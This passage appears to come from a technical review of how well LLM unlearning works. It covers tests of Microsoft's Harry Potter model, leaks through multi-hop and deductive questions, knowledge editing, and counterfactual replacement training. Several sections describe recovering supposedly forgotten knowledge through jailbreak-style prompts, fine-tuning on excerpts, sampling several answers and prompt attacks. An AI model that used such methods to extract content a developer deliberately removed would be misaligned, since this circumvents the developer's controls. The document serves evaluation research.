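Lynch and colleagues ran eight tests on the released model, using a familiarity score as their starting point. They measured a score of 0.09, 77 per cent below the original model's. Eldan and Russinovich reported scores of 0.290 before unlearning and 0.007 after, a drop of 98 per cent. A different amount of training does not explain the gap, because the benchmark results Eldan and Russinovich report for their finished model match those at step 80, and familiarity had already fallen to 0.007 by then.

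The scoring rule is probably not the cause either. Lynch and colleagues, who thank Eldan for supplying evaluation prompts, give 1 point for a detail unique to the books and 0.2 for a typical theme, the same five-to-one weighting as the original, then divide by the number of completions. Their method also supports reading the original score as a fraction of the maximum, which would make 0.007 about two points over 300 prompts.

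A more likely explanation is that the two tests used different graders. Thaker and colleagues, who had been in touch with one of the researchers, suggest that Lynch's group graded the completions with a slightly different model from Eldan and Russinovich's. The scores fit this explanation well. A score of 0.09 after a 77 per cent drop puts the original model at about 0.39. That is about 0.10 higher than in the first test, while the unlearned model scored about 0.08 higher. A lenient grader that raised both scores by the same amount would produce nearly that result. Adding 0.09 to each of Eldan and Russinovich's scores gives 0.380 and 0.097, a drop of 74 per cent.

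Separate evidence suggests that the grading instructions produce false alarms. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, tried them with GPT-4o mini on 50 questions. Even when they accepted only the highest grade, only 28 per cent of the flagged answers actually showed knowledge of the series. Eldan and Russinovich checked their final completions by hand, but they don't make clear whether they corrected the published scores, so the explanation remains a fairly good guess.

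Scores from a third group show how much depends on the set-up. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes new copies of Llama 2 trained on generic versions of the novels:

| Test | Original Llama 2 | After unlearning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Russinovich, their model | 0.290 | 0.007 | 98% |
| Lynch and colleagues, the same model | about 0.39 | 0.09 | 77% |
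| Newly trained copies | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |

The original Llama 2 is the same model in all three rows, but its highest score is nearly twice its lowest. Comparing familiarity scores across papers is therefore close to meaningless, though all three papers found that unlearning removed most of whatever the test measures.

### Familiarity in other languages and with reminders

Lynch and colleagues first tested the model on prompts that GPT-4 had translated into Spanish and Russian, because fine-tuning in one language doesn't always affect a model's behaviour in others. Although the unlearning training was only in English, the Harry Potter model was less familiar with the books than the original model in both languages. However, the original model scored much lower on the translated prompts than on the English ones, which left less room for a difference.

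The next test used two prompts modelled on known jailbreaks. The prompts modestly raised the Harry Potter model's familiarity and narrowed the gap with the original model.

A third test put reminders before the question, either the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series. Both raised the score, again in absolute terms and relative to the original model. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the summaries name Hermione, Voldemort and Hogwarts. If the grader was given only the short test prompt, a name copied from the summary would have counted as something the model remembered.

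Most of the individual scores appear only as bars in a chart, but the experiment with newly trained copies repeated these conditions and gives figures:

| Condition | Original Llama 2 | Unlearned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.533 | 0.044 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.463 | 0.059 |
| Summary of the series first | 0.575 | 0.071 |
| Excerpt from the novels first | 0.705 | 0.037 |

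The summary helped the unlearned copies most, but they still scored 88 per cent below the original model when it was given the same summary. The unlearned copies scored slightly lower in Spanish than in English, while the original scored higher, so the Spanish test could readily detect forgetting. By this measure, replacement training held up well against simple attempts to get around it.

### Further training on the novels

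Lynch and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three novels, using either 800 sentences (about 1 per cent of the whole series) or 8,000 (about 10 per cent). They trained only a small set of added weights, to imitate someone with little computing power. After 8,000 sentences, the Harry Potter model was about as familiar with the series as the original Llama 2 was before the extra training, but still less familiar with it than a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same sentences.

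The training may have revived knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the same facts again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that the excerpts directly answer some of the test prompts, such as those about Harry's friends. Giving the same training to a model that had never seen the novels would have shown how much 8,000 sentences can teach from nothing. Hu and colleagues later restored forgotten material in models they had unlearned themselves, using small amounts of partial or loosely related text that did not contain the answers.

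### Trivia questions

The fifth test produced the most damaging result. Lynch and colleagues asked the model 1,239 trivia questions about the series, written by GPT-4, in two formats. In the first, the model chose between two answers, and the wrong one was either easy to reject or "hard", meaning more plausible and closer to the books. In the second, the model wrote a short answer, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong.

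On questions with two answer choices, the Harry Potter model did only slightly worse than the original, and on short-answer questions it did slightly better. Unlearning almost certainly didn't teach it more about the books, so that advantage probably comes from noise in the grading or a change in how the model words its answers. Even so, a model that had lost most of its knowledge of the books should have done clearly worse on both kinds of question.

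Lynch and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that the familiarity test rewards a model for avoiding words from the books, which is what the model was trained to do. A model can pick "A" or "B" without producing any of those words.

One published example shows that familiarity and knowledge are only loosely connected. In the prompt, Ron accidentally casts a spell, and the model fills in its effect. The original model writes that Hermione shrinks, and the Harry Potter model writes that a portal opens in the living room. Neither continuation contains a fact from the novels, so this prompt is a weak test of what either model knows.

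Avoiding vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because short answers require names too, such as "Hedwig" for a sample question about Harry's owl. The form of the text may also matter. Most of the forget set was narrative, so the model may have learned to continue a story differently without changing how it answers questions. Refusal training on RWKU had the opposite weakness, with large effects on direct questions and small effects on fill-in-the-blank sentences. In both cases, forgetting was strongest in the form of text used in training.

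In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), the original model answered 66.4 per cent of four-option Harry Potter questions correctly and the unlearned one 58.6 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so unlearning removed about a fifth of the original model's advantage over guessing. In the same experiment, the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 47.0 to 43.1 per cent, a larger drop than on most of the benchmarks that Eldan and Russinovich chose.

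The seriousness of the trivia result depends on what the model was supposed to forget. Microsoft describes a model without "(almost) all knowledge" of the series, and the model failed by that standard. If the aim was only to undo the influence of the novels, the result is weaker evidence of failure, because a model retrained without them might still know the name of Harry's owl. Lynch and colleagues had no such retrained model for comparison. Trivia questions also don't test whether the model can reproduce Rowling's sentences.

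### Probes of hidden states

A model may also contain answers that it does not give. Lynch and colleagues looked for these by training probes on the activations at every layer, using the two-choice questions. They trained some probes on the correct answers and others without labels, by finding a direction in the activations that separates a claim from its opposite.

On the easy questions, the probes trained on correct answers were equally accurate with both models, and more accurate than the original Llama 2's own answers. On the hard questions, they were somewhat less accurate with the Harry Potter model, but still more accurate than Llama 2's own answers. The probes trained without labels gave similar results on the easy questions, though their accuracy varied from layer to layer. On the hard questions, they were barely as accurate as the models' own answers, so those results were largely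 inconclusive.

Nobody has ruled out another explanation for the probe result on the easy questions. A probe can learn which of two answers sounds more like part of a story about wizards, and a model's activations could carry that information even if the model didn't know the plot. This objection applies less to the hard questions, where the probes showed a small loss that matches the small loss in the multiple-choice scores.

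### An instruction to forget

In the seventh test, Lynch and colleagues instructed the original Llama 2 to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. One version of the instruction said that the user was trying to hide the model's knowledge from copyright lawyers. The instructions lowered the original model's familiarity score, but not to the level of the Harry Potter model. They barely changed the Harry Potter model's own score. Fine-tuning therefore reduced familiarity more than instructions did, at least in a model of this size.

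Instructions compared better with fine-tuning when they were given to more capable models. Thaker and colleagues found that an instruction cut the familiarity of Llama 2 7B by half. The same instruction worked better on the 13-billion-parameter version than 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's training had on the smaller model. GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than all the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones, mostly because it refused to answer. When Shostack asked GPT-4 to act like a model trained to forget the series, it replied that it could not give information about a character from Harry Potter, which revealed that it still connected the character with the series.

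The instruction also lowered Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 0.577 to 0.189. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25.

### Damage to related subjects

For the last test, Lynch and colleagues wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five related subjects: English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the production of the Harry Potter films. The Harry Potter model showed less familiarity with four of the five than the original did, and Lynch and colleagues single out English mythology and the films.

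Given Microsoft's description, the plan arguably included removing knowledge of the films, but it did not include removing knowledge of English mythology. However, this test again uses the familiarity score, with the subject's name changed in the grading instructions, so it has the same weakness as before. If the model learned a general habit of replacing distinctive names with ordinary ones, it would lose points on mythology even if it still knew the myths. Trivia questions on all five subjects would have shown whether the model had lost knowledge or learned this habit, but Lynch and colleagues asked them only about Harry Potter.

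### Other models and later methods

All eight tests concern a single model with 7 billion parameters, and the same recipe gives different results elsewhere. To and Le applied it to several models and counted how often a completion contained a correct reference to the series, using a stricter grader than the original one:

| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0.0% |
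| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% |

On ordinary prompts, the smallest model appears to have no remaining knowledge of Harry Potter, which is consistent with Eldan and Russinovich's own score. The two larger models knew more to begin with and kept a fair part of it. The method's settings may simply suit the model Eldan and Russinovich chose them for, but anyone who judged the method by its first success would have expected too much of it on a larger model.

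The tests also cannot settle how well newer methods work. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* introduces a method that lowers the probability of tokens a model favours when told that it is an expert on the subject, an idea related to subtracting a reinforced model. It reduced accuracy on the four-option test to 38.3 per cent, much closer to guessing than the Harry Potter model's 58.6 per cent. But in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which covers eight techniques, the same method was vulnerable to certain prompt changes, while two others were robust. A low multiple-choice score is therefore not enough to show that a method works either. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a review of twelve methods, argues that the field relies too heavily on such questions, just as Eldan and Russinovich relied on completions.

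Sampling several answers to the same question can reveal leaks that a single answer misses. *Leak@k* measures the chance that forgotten knowledge appears at least once in k attempts, and finds leakage across methods on TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Shostack had already seen this problem with "muggle", when the model named the series only on the second attempt at an identical question.

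## What leaks through indirect questions

Most questions used to test the Harry Potter model were about the series itself. A model can answer every direct question about a fact falsely and still reveal the truth when a question depends on that fact without asking for it. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget that Tom Cruise is an American citizen by training it to answer "Japan" when asked his nationality.

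The old fact can leak through three indirect routes. The first is a multi-hop question, which requires joining two or more facts. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which continent is Tom Cruise's country on?", which requires his citizenship and the country's location. The second is deduction from other facts the model still gives. If it still answers that Cruise was born in the state of New York, a reader can conclude that he is probably American. The third is another name for the same person, such as Thomas Cruise Mapother IV, which may not appear anywhere in the training questions.

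### One replaced fact and its consequences

The table shows the answers that fit three different nationalities, and invented answers from a model that has only partly adopted the replacement:

| Question about Tom Cruise | If American | If Japanese | If Canadian | Partly changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is he a citizen of? | United States | Japan | Canada | Japan |
| Which continent is it on? | North America | Asia | North America | North America |
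| What is its capital? | Washington | Tokyo | Ottawa | Washington |
| What is its main language? | English | Japanese | English | Japanese |

The model's answers about the continent and the capital still point to the old fact. "North America" narrows the answer to about twenty countries, and "Washington" identifies the United States.

If the developer had chosen Canada as the replacement, the false account would differ from the true one only in the capital. A replacement similar to the truth requires changing fewer related facts, but it also leaves more of the truth in place. It makes testing harder too, because "North America" would be correct under both accounts and a test would be wrong to count it as a leak.

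A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model used the old fact. In an example from *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), the original model had to name the continent of the country that the rugby team Castres Olympique comes from. It placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France, but still correctly answered "Europe".

### Why the old answers survive

The training loss doesn't include the question about the continent, so whether that answer changes depends on how the model produces it. If the model derives the continent from Cruise's country, changing the country also changes the continent. But the model may have learned a direct association between Cruise and North America, or it may infer the United States from his birthplace and his films. Training on the nationality question could leave these associations unchanged.

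*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) draws on theories of human memory to propose a similar mechanism. If unlearning suppresses an answer but leaves the pathways between related concepts intact, the prompts that still leak the answer should be those that activate the most closely connected concepts.

Writing out the steps may help a replacement answer carry over to related questions. If asked which continent Tom Cruise's country of citizenship is in, a model that first writes "Tom Cruise is a citizen of Japan" will probably answer Asia, whereas one that must answer immediately may use the old association. Reasoning can also bring the old fact back if the model's first step is a question that the developer never trained it on.

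A full replacement must therefore change every answer that depends on the old fact, unless the new fact leads to the same answer. Training the model to answer "I don't know" is less demanding, because its answers must no longer reveal the old continent but don't have to supply a new one.

### Chains of facts

Choi and colleagues tested chains with MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-hop questions about real people, companies and places. They had Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi-3.5 Mini unlearn 5 per cent of the single facts, or 523 facts. They then asked questions of two to four steps, most of which depended on one forgotten fact. A model counted as knowing an answer if it ranked the right one first. Each method in the table also trained on a retain set, because without one every model collapsed:

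| | Forgotten facts, asked directly | Multi-hop questions that need them | Other multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 66.8% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama, preference for "I don't know" | 65.4% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Llama, NPO | 66.8% | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Phi, before unlearning | 89.1% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 34.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
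| Phi, preference for "I don't know" | 38.8% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| Phi, NPO | 36.6% | 88.5% | 90.2% |

The Llama results are weaker evidence than the Phi results, because Llama still recalled two-thirds of the facts it was supposed to forget. Phi's accuracy on those facts fell by more than half, yet it did about as well as before, or better, on the multi-hop questions that needed them. The last column helps separate forgetting from other effects of training. With each method, Phi scored only 2 to 4 points lower on the affected chains than on other chains.

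When Choi and colleagues enlarged the forget set, scores fell further on the affected chains, but also on the others. They conclude that the models may have been losing knowledge in general, not just what followed from the forgotten facts.

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy that works outside the model's weights. GPT-4o breaks a question into single steps, the original model answers each one, and the unlearned model scores how unlikely each answer is. If any score is too high, the system refuses to answer. With NPO on Llama, this cut accuracy on the affected chains from 90.0 to 7.4 per cent, and on other chains from 95.4 to 86.2 per cent. But the system has to keep running the original model, which still has all the knowledge the developer wanted to remove. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not erase anything and that more advanced attacks might still extract the knowledge.

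FaithUn, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests for both leaks and excessive forgetting. It has 664 basic questions about 200 famous people, 1,992 rewordings of those questions and 1,714 multi-hop questions. Another 4,671 questions have the same answer as a basic question but concern someone else. After unlearning that Tom Cruise is American, for example, a model should no longer name his continent, but it should still identify Andy Warhol as American. The questions with shared answers detect methods that make "U.S.A." a less likely answer to everything.

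Yang and colleagues found that existing methods did not reliably satisfy both requirements. Their tests are multiple choice, which makes leaks easier to find because the right answer is among the options the model sees. But the definition also counts a lucky guess as a leak, and a model that doesn't know Cruise's nationality could easily guess North America.

### Facts that others imply

The forgotten fact can also be the conclusion of a deduction, rather than a step in a chain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. If a model no longer outputs that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but still outputs that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone who asks both questions can deduce the forgotten fact.

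Let K be the facts that the model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules, such as the rule that a husband's child is also the wife's. Let Ω(K, R) stand for everything that follows from the facts and the rules. Wu and colleagues call a fact k deeply unlearned if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

Nobody should be able to deduce the fact from the facts that remain. In the simple version of the example, removing the target and either of the two supporting facts is enough. A larger family allows more deductions, so unlearning one fact deeply can require removing more than ten facts.

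A replacement has to meet a further condition. If N is the set of new facts that the model learns, then

$$k_{\text{new}} \in \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup N,\, R\big), \qquad k \notin \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup N,\, R\big)$$

and nothing in the result should contradict anything else. For example, if the model learns that Camila's child is someone called Ivy, then Ivy needs a father, and Wyatt needs another mother.

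Wu and colleagues built a family tree of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then tried to unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. To measure recall, they took a smallest set of facts whose removal would stop the target from being deduced, and calculated the share of that set that the method had removed. If the set contains the target and one supporting fact, removing only the target gives a recall of one half. If several such sets exist, they used the one that gave the highest recall. They also measured accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model still knew.

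The table shows average accuracy once a method had reached a recall of at least 0.8:

| | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Harry Potter formula | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model. No method kept accuracy at 0.8. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2, where the model still lost 23 per cent of its other facts, or about 160 of the 700, when a single relationship was deeply unlearned. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss, so the damage came from removing the supporting facts.

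The bottom row tests Eldan and Russinovich's subtraction formula without their dictionary of substitute names. Wu and colleagues applied the formula to the model's probabilities as it generated text. They attribute its low scores to the ReLU, which limits the subtraction to answers that training on the facts made more likely. Training on "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" may not make "Xavier Ross" a more likely answer to the question about Wyatt's father. If it doesn't, the formula does not suppress that answer, however large α is (they tried 10<sup>8</sup>). This is a weakness of the formula, but the test omits the dictionary, which produced most of the forgetting in the original method.

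The recall score also leaves the deduction to a person. It measures whether the supporting facts are still available, not whether the model would combine them by itself. This standard is sensible against a determined attacker, but it probably overstates what an ordinary user would learn.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that a forgotten fact can also persist through facts that correlate with it but don't prove it, and it takes the model's confidence into account. For example, Cruise's birth in New York makes it likely, but not certain, that he is American.

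### Which supporting facts to remove

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, bring deduction back to Harry Potter. A model may forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still know that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. Their method searches the model for such paths, then chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks them all:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

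C can be any set of facts that cuts every path, and u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, which estimates how much would be lost by removing it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.9 that Molly is Ron's mother, 0.7 that Arthur is Ginny's father and 0.6 that Molly is Ginny's mother. The total is 1.8 for Ron's parents and 1.3 for Ginny's, so the method removes the facts about Ginny's parents.

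Wang, Niu and colleagues had two recent open models unlearn 100 facts about the series, chosen because they had the most supporting paths. They compared removing only the targets, removing every supporting fact that the search had found, and removing the cheapest cut. These are the results for NPO:

| | Supporting paths weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
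| Qwen3.5 27B, all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, cheapest cut | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The minimum cut weakened more paths than removing only the targets did, and it avoided Gemma's complete collapse. The first row is surprising because Qwen had not been trained to forget any supporting facts. Training it to forget 100 closely connected targets apparently damaged many of their neighbours as well. This damage disappeared when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. In that setup, NPO's score fell to −0.17 when only the targets were removed, meaning the model became more confident in the supporting facts. With the minimum cut, the score was 0.34.

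These experiments used only methods that suppress answers. Replacement would make the cut harder, because each fact in it would need a new value. If Arthur and Molly are not Ginny's parents, other people must be, and her surname no longer fits the story.

### Six kinds of indirect question

Most benchmarks use only simple chains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in August, covers six forms of reasoning. It has 3,000 questions about real-world facts, 500 for each form, and a smaller set about Harry Potter.

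Their forgetting score, which is unrelated to TOFU's forget quality, is the percentage of its original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}\right)$$

A score of 100 means that the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means that it answers more of them correctly than before. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B. The examples follow the benchmark's own, except for the one about Lily Evans:

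| Form | Example | Task vector | Gradient ascent | Flattened logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which country was Louis Joseph a citizen of? | 59.0 | 72.0 | 21.0 |
| Chain | On which continent did he hold citizenship? | 63.5 | 82.8 | 11.3 |
| Rule applied to a case | What must Harry do as a Seeker in Quidditch? | 52.7 | 76.7 | −26.0 |
| Another name | Whom did Lily Evans (Lily Potter) marry? | 39.8 | 69.1 | 76.0 |
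| Shared property | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 69.4 | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| Elimination | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | 34.9 | 33.3 | 78.6 |
| Backwards from a denied consequence | If all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X does not, what follows? | 27.6 | 88.6 | 14.6 |

The task vector method scores 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on reasoning backwards from a denied consequence, so someone who tested only chains would think the model had forgotten much more than it had. The hardest form of question varies by method. Gradient ascent did best on the backwards questions and worst on elimination, while Zhai and colleagues' method of flattening the leading logits did well on elimination and badly on rules.

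Some of the backwards questions may not measure knowledge. In the example, a reader who has never heard of Dumbledore can conclude that X is not one of his students, because the question supplies both the rule and the denial. If many questions are like this, a low score may reflect the model's ability to reason rather than its memory of the forgotten fact. Testing a model that never learned the facts would show how many of the questions can be answered by logic alone.

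The results for other names are easier to interpret, because the model has to supply the fact itself. Qian and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and the task vector method on three models. In eight of the nine combinations, forgetting was weaker when the question used another name than when it was direct. The gap was largest for the task vector method on Qwen3 14B, where the score dropped from 60.9 to 39.4. Replacement methods that train on one name could easily have the same problem, so it would make sense to include known aliases in their training data.

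Answers to multi-hop questions were also often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. When the researchers sampled five answers instead of taking the most likely one, Llama gave the right answer to 42 per cent of the direct questions and 56 per cent of the multi-hop questions whose answers it had apparently forgotten after gradient ascent.

None of the six methods in the benchmark trains the model on replacement answers. The methods are gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors, flattened logits, one that disturbs the model's internal representations, and one that shifts its attention away from important words. The benchmark therefore shows how suppressed facts leak, but a model that has learned a competing answer might respond differently to the same questions.

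### What knowledge editing shows

The closest direct evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model, usually to correct or update it. An editor who changes someone's citizenship from American to Japanese has the same task as a developer who makes that change to hide the truth. But the editor wants the model to use the new fact when answering related questions, and may not care whether the old one can still be recovered.

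MQuAKE began as a test of editing. Each case contains an edit, a chain of facts before and after the edit, and questions with both the old and the new answers. The edits are false facts in one part of the dataset and real changes over time in the other. RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), also tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. Choi and colleagues cite both among the evidence that editing methods often change a single fact without reliably updating the facts that depend on it. COMPKE (2025) continues this work with more complex questions.

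Wang and colleagues point out in their work on supporting paths that editing and deep unlearning follow the connections between facts in opposite directions. Editing research starts from a changed fact and checks its consequences, while deep unlearning starts from the target fact and looks for other facts that could restore it. A convincing replacement has to account for both the consequences and the supporting facts, so success on an editing benchmark would cover only half the problem.

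*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) compares two editing methods with ordinary unlearning. Its benchmark draws on a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people and things. It has 1,614 questions about facts to be forgotten, including direct questions, reworded questions, chains of two or three steps, and reversed questions that give the answer and ask for the subject. The facts to be kept are more than three links away from the target, so that nobody can use them to infer it. Training used only direct questions.

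The first three columns of results are one minus the word overlap with the true answer, so higher scores mean more forgetting. The last column is the overlap on facts that the model should keep:

| | Direct | Reversed | Multi-hop | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
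| WISE (editing) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| NPO with neighbouring facts | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| NPO with neighbouring facts | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Editing did not reliably make models forget facts when they were asked multi-hop questions. In the clearest case, WISE tripled Mistral's forgetting on direct questions, but the model's answers to multi-hop questions overlapped slightly more with the truth than before the edit. AlphaEdit did better on multi-hop questions with Mistral, but it also removed nearly half of what the model should have kept.

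Dahal and colleagues combine NPO with training on ten related facts per target. After this training, Llama's multi-hop answers contained no trace of the true answer, a much better result than Choi and colleagues got by training on a general retain set. But the score cannot distinguish a wrong answer from gibberish, and reversed questions still caused leaks in both models.

A larger gap for replacement is that the scoring measures whether an answer resembles the old fact, but not whether it agrees with the new one. Up to a quarter of the edited models' answers were refusals, so the edits did not always produce a substitute fact.

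### Would a consistent false account leak less?

A model trained on the answers that Tom Cruise is Japanese, that his country is in Asia and that he votes in Tokyo should in theory learn these consequences directly, without having to derive them. But a developer who writes each false answer separately might give his country as Japan in one answer and imply South America in another. Ye and colleagues call this an implicit conflict, because no two training examples give different values for the same fact. Implicit conflicts are hard to detect because they appear only when someone combines several examples.

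Slocum and colleagues tested distant inferences after document training, and their results offer some support. But the tests measured how far the new claim had spread, not whether someone could still deduce the old fact.

None of the experiments by Choi, Wu, Qian or Dahal and their colleagues compares a consistent false account with separately written false answers. MQuAKE has most of the data needed for this comparison, because it includes the old and new answers to each multi-hop question. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same number of examples, one with consistent false answers and the other with separately written ones, and count how often each gives the old answer, the new one or something else. They would have to keep the test questions out of the training data, because a model that had memorised "Asia" as the answer to one question might still answer the next with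 "Washington".

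## Contradictory replacements and the spread of fabrication

Ye and colleagues compared how much consistent and contradictory false accounts damage a model's other knowledge. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B unlearn famous people from the RWKU benchmark, using seven methods that either suppress the old text, teach refusals or teach falsehoods. The methods that taught falsehoods did the most damage. They attribute this to contradictions in the training passages, and also argue that these methods make a model more likely to invent things about unrelated subjects.

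### Retain cost

Forgetting alone is easy, because any training that wrecks a model also removes the target knowledge. Ye and colleagues therefore measure retain cost, the accuracy a model loses on facts it should keep divided by the accuracy it loses on facts it should forget:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}{\Delta_{\text{forget}}}$$

With gradient ascent, for example, Llama lost 0.128 on the facts to keep and 0.455 on the facts to forget, a cost of 0.28.

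| Training | Llama, facts to forget | Llama, facts to keep | Llama, cost | Mistral, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusals | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Preference for refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Preference for false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
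| False passages only | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

The last method, which trains on invented biographies with ordinary cross-entropy, is the only one that removed more of what the model should keep than of what it should forget. This is partly because it removed so little of the target knowledge, as expected of training that never penalises the old answer. AltPO does penalise the old answer, and it causes only slightly more collateral loss than preference training on refusals. The claim that training on falsehoods causes several times as much collateral loss as other methods therefore applies mainly to false passages.

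The ratio also compares methods that stopped at different levels of forgetting. AltPO removed more target knowledge from Llama than any other method. If removing the last target facts also removes more neighbouring facts than removing the earlier ones, AltPO's ratio would look worse than it would have at gradient ascent's level of forgetting. This can't explain the poor ratio for the false passages, which removed the least target knowledge.

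Ye and colleagues describe the facts the model should keep as unrelated to the target, but RWKU draws these facts from subjects linked to the target's Wikipedia page, such as the film of Stephen King's *The Shining*. If a model has learned that King had a different career, it might get a question about the film wrong because it has applied the false story too widely, not because training damaged it at random.

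### Two kinds of contradiction

Counterfactual tuning usually needs many passages about each person. Ye and colleagues collect all the claims that the passages imply and look for two kinds of conflict. In an explicit conflict, two claims directly contradict each other, as when one passage has King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. An implicit conflict appears only when several claims are considered together. For example, if one passage changes the birth year of King's father to 1950 and another changes that of King's grandfather to 1960, the family tree becomes impossible.

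In CiPO, Li, Chen and Ding use a prompt that contains one question and its original answer, with an instruction to write a new answer that changes every fact. The prompt includes no other answers about the same person, so the invented facts can conflict from one answer to the next.

### The gradient test

Counting contradictions in free text is difficult, so Ye and colleagues look for their effect on training. For each passage x, they compute the gradient g(x), which records how the loss changes with each trainable weight. They then take the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients. A small training step of size η on one passage changes the loss on another by approximately

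$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(x') \approx -\eta\, g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

Learning one passage makes the other more likely if the similarity is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Llama was trained for 100 steps on separate passages before similarities were measured, because those measured at the start were all close to zero. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs of true passages about a person had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of pairs of false passages written without any common plan.

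For N gradients of equal length whose average pairwise similarity is c, the length of their mean, relative to one gradient, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

With a batch of 16 passages and an average similarity of zero, roughly where the unplanned passages were centred, the result is 0.25, so three-quarters of the signal cancels out. This explains well why a model learns contradictory passages slowly, but it explains damage to other knowledge less well, because cancellation alone would make the weights move less. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which conflicting gradients disturbed a model's weights excessively, but their test does not measure how far the weights moved.

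### Writing one false life

To remove the contradictions, Ye and colleagues plan the whole false biography before writing any passages:

1. Extract checkable facts about the person from a real biography, such as date and place of birth, education and family.
2. Have a language model replace them with false values that agree with one another. If the new birthplace is Beijing, the country must be China.
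3. Generate 500 varied passages from this profile, check each against it with a pattern-matching program, and replace any that fail.

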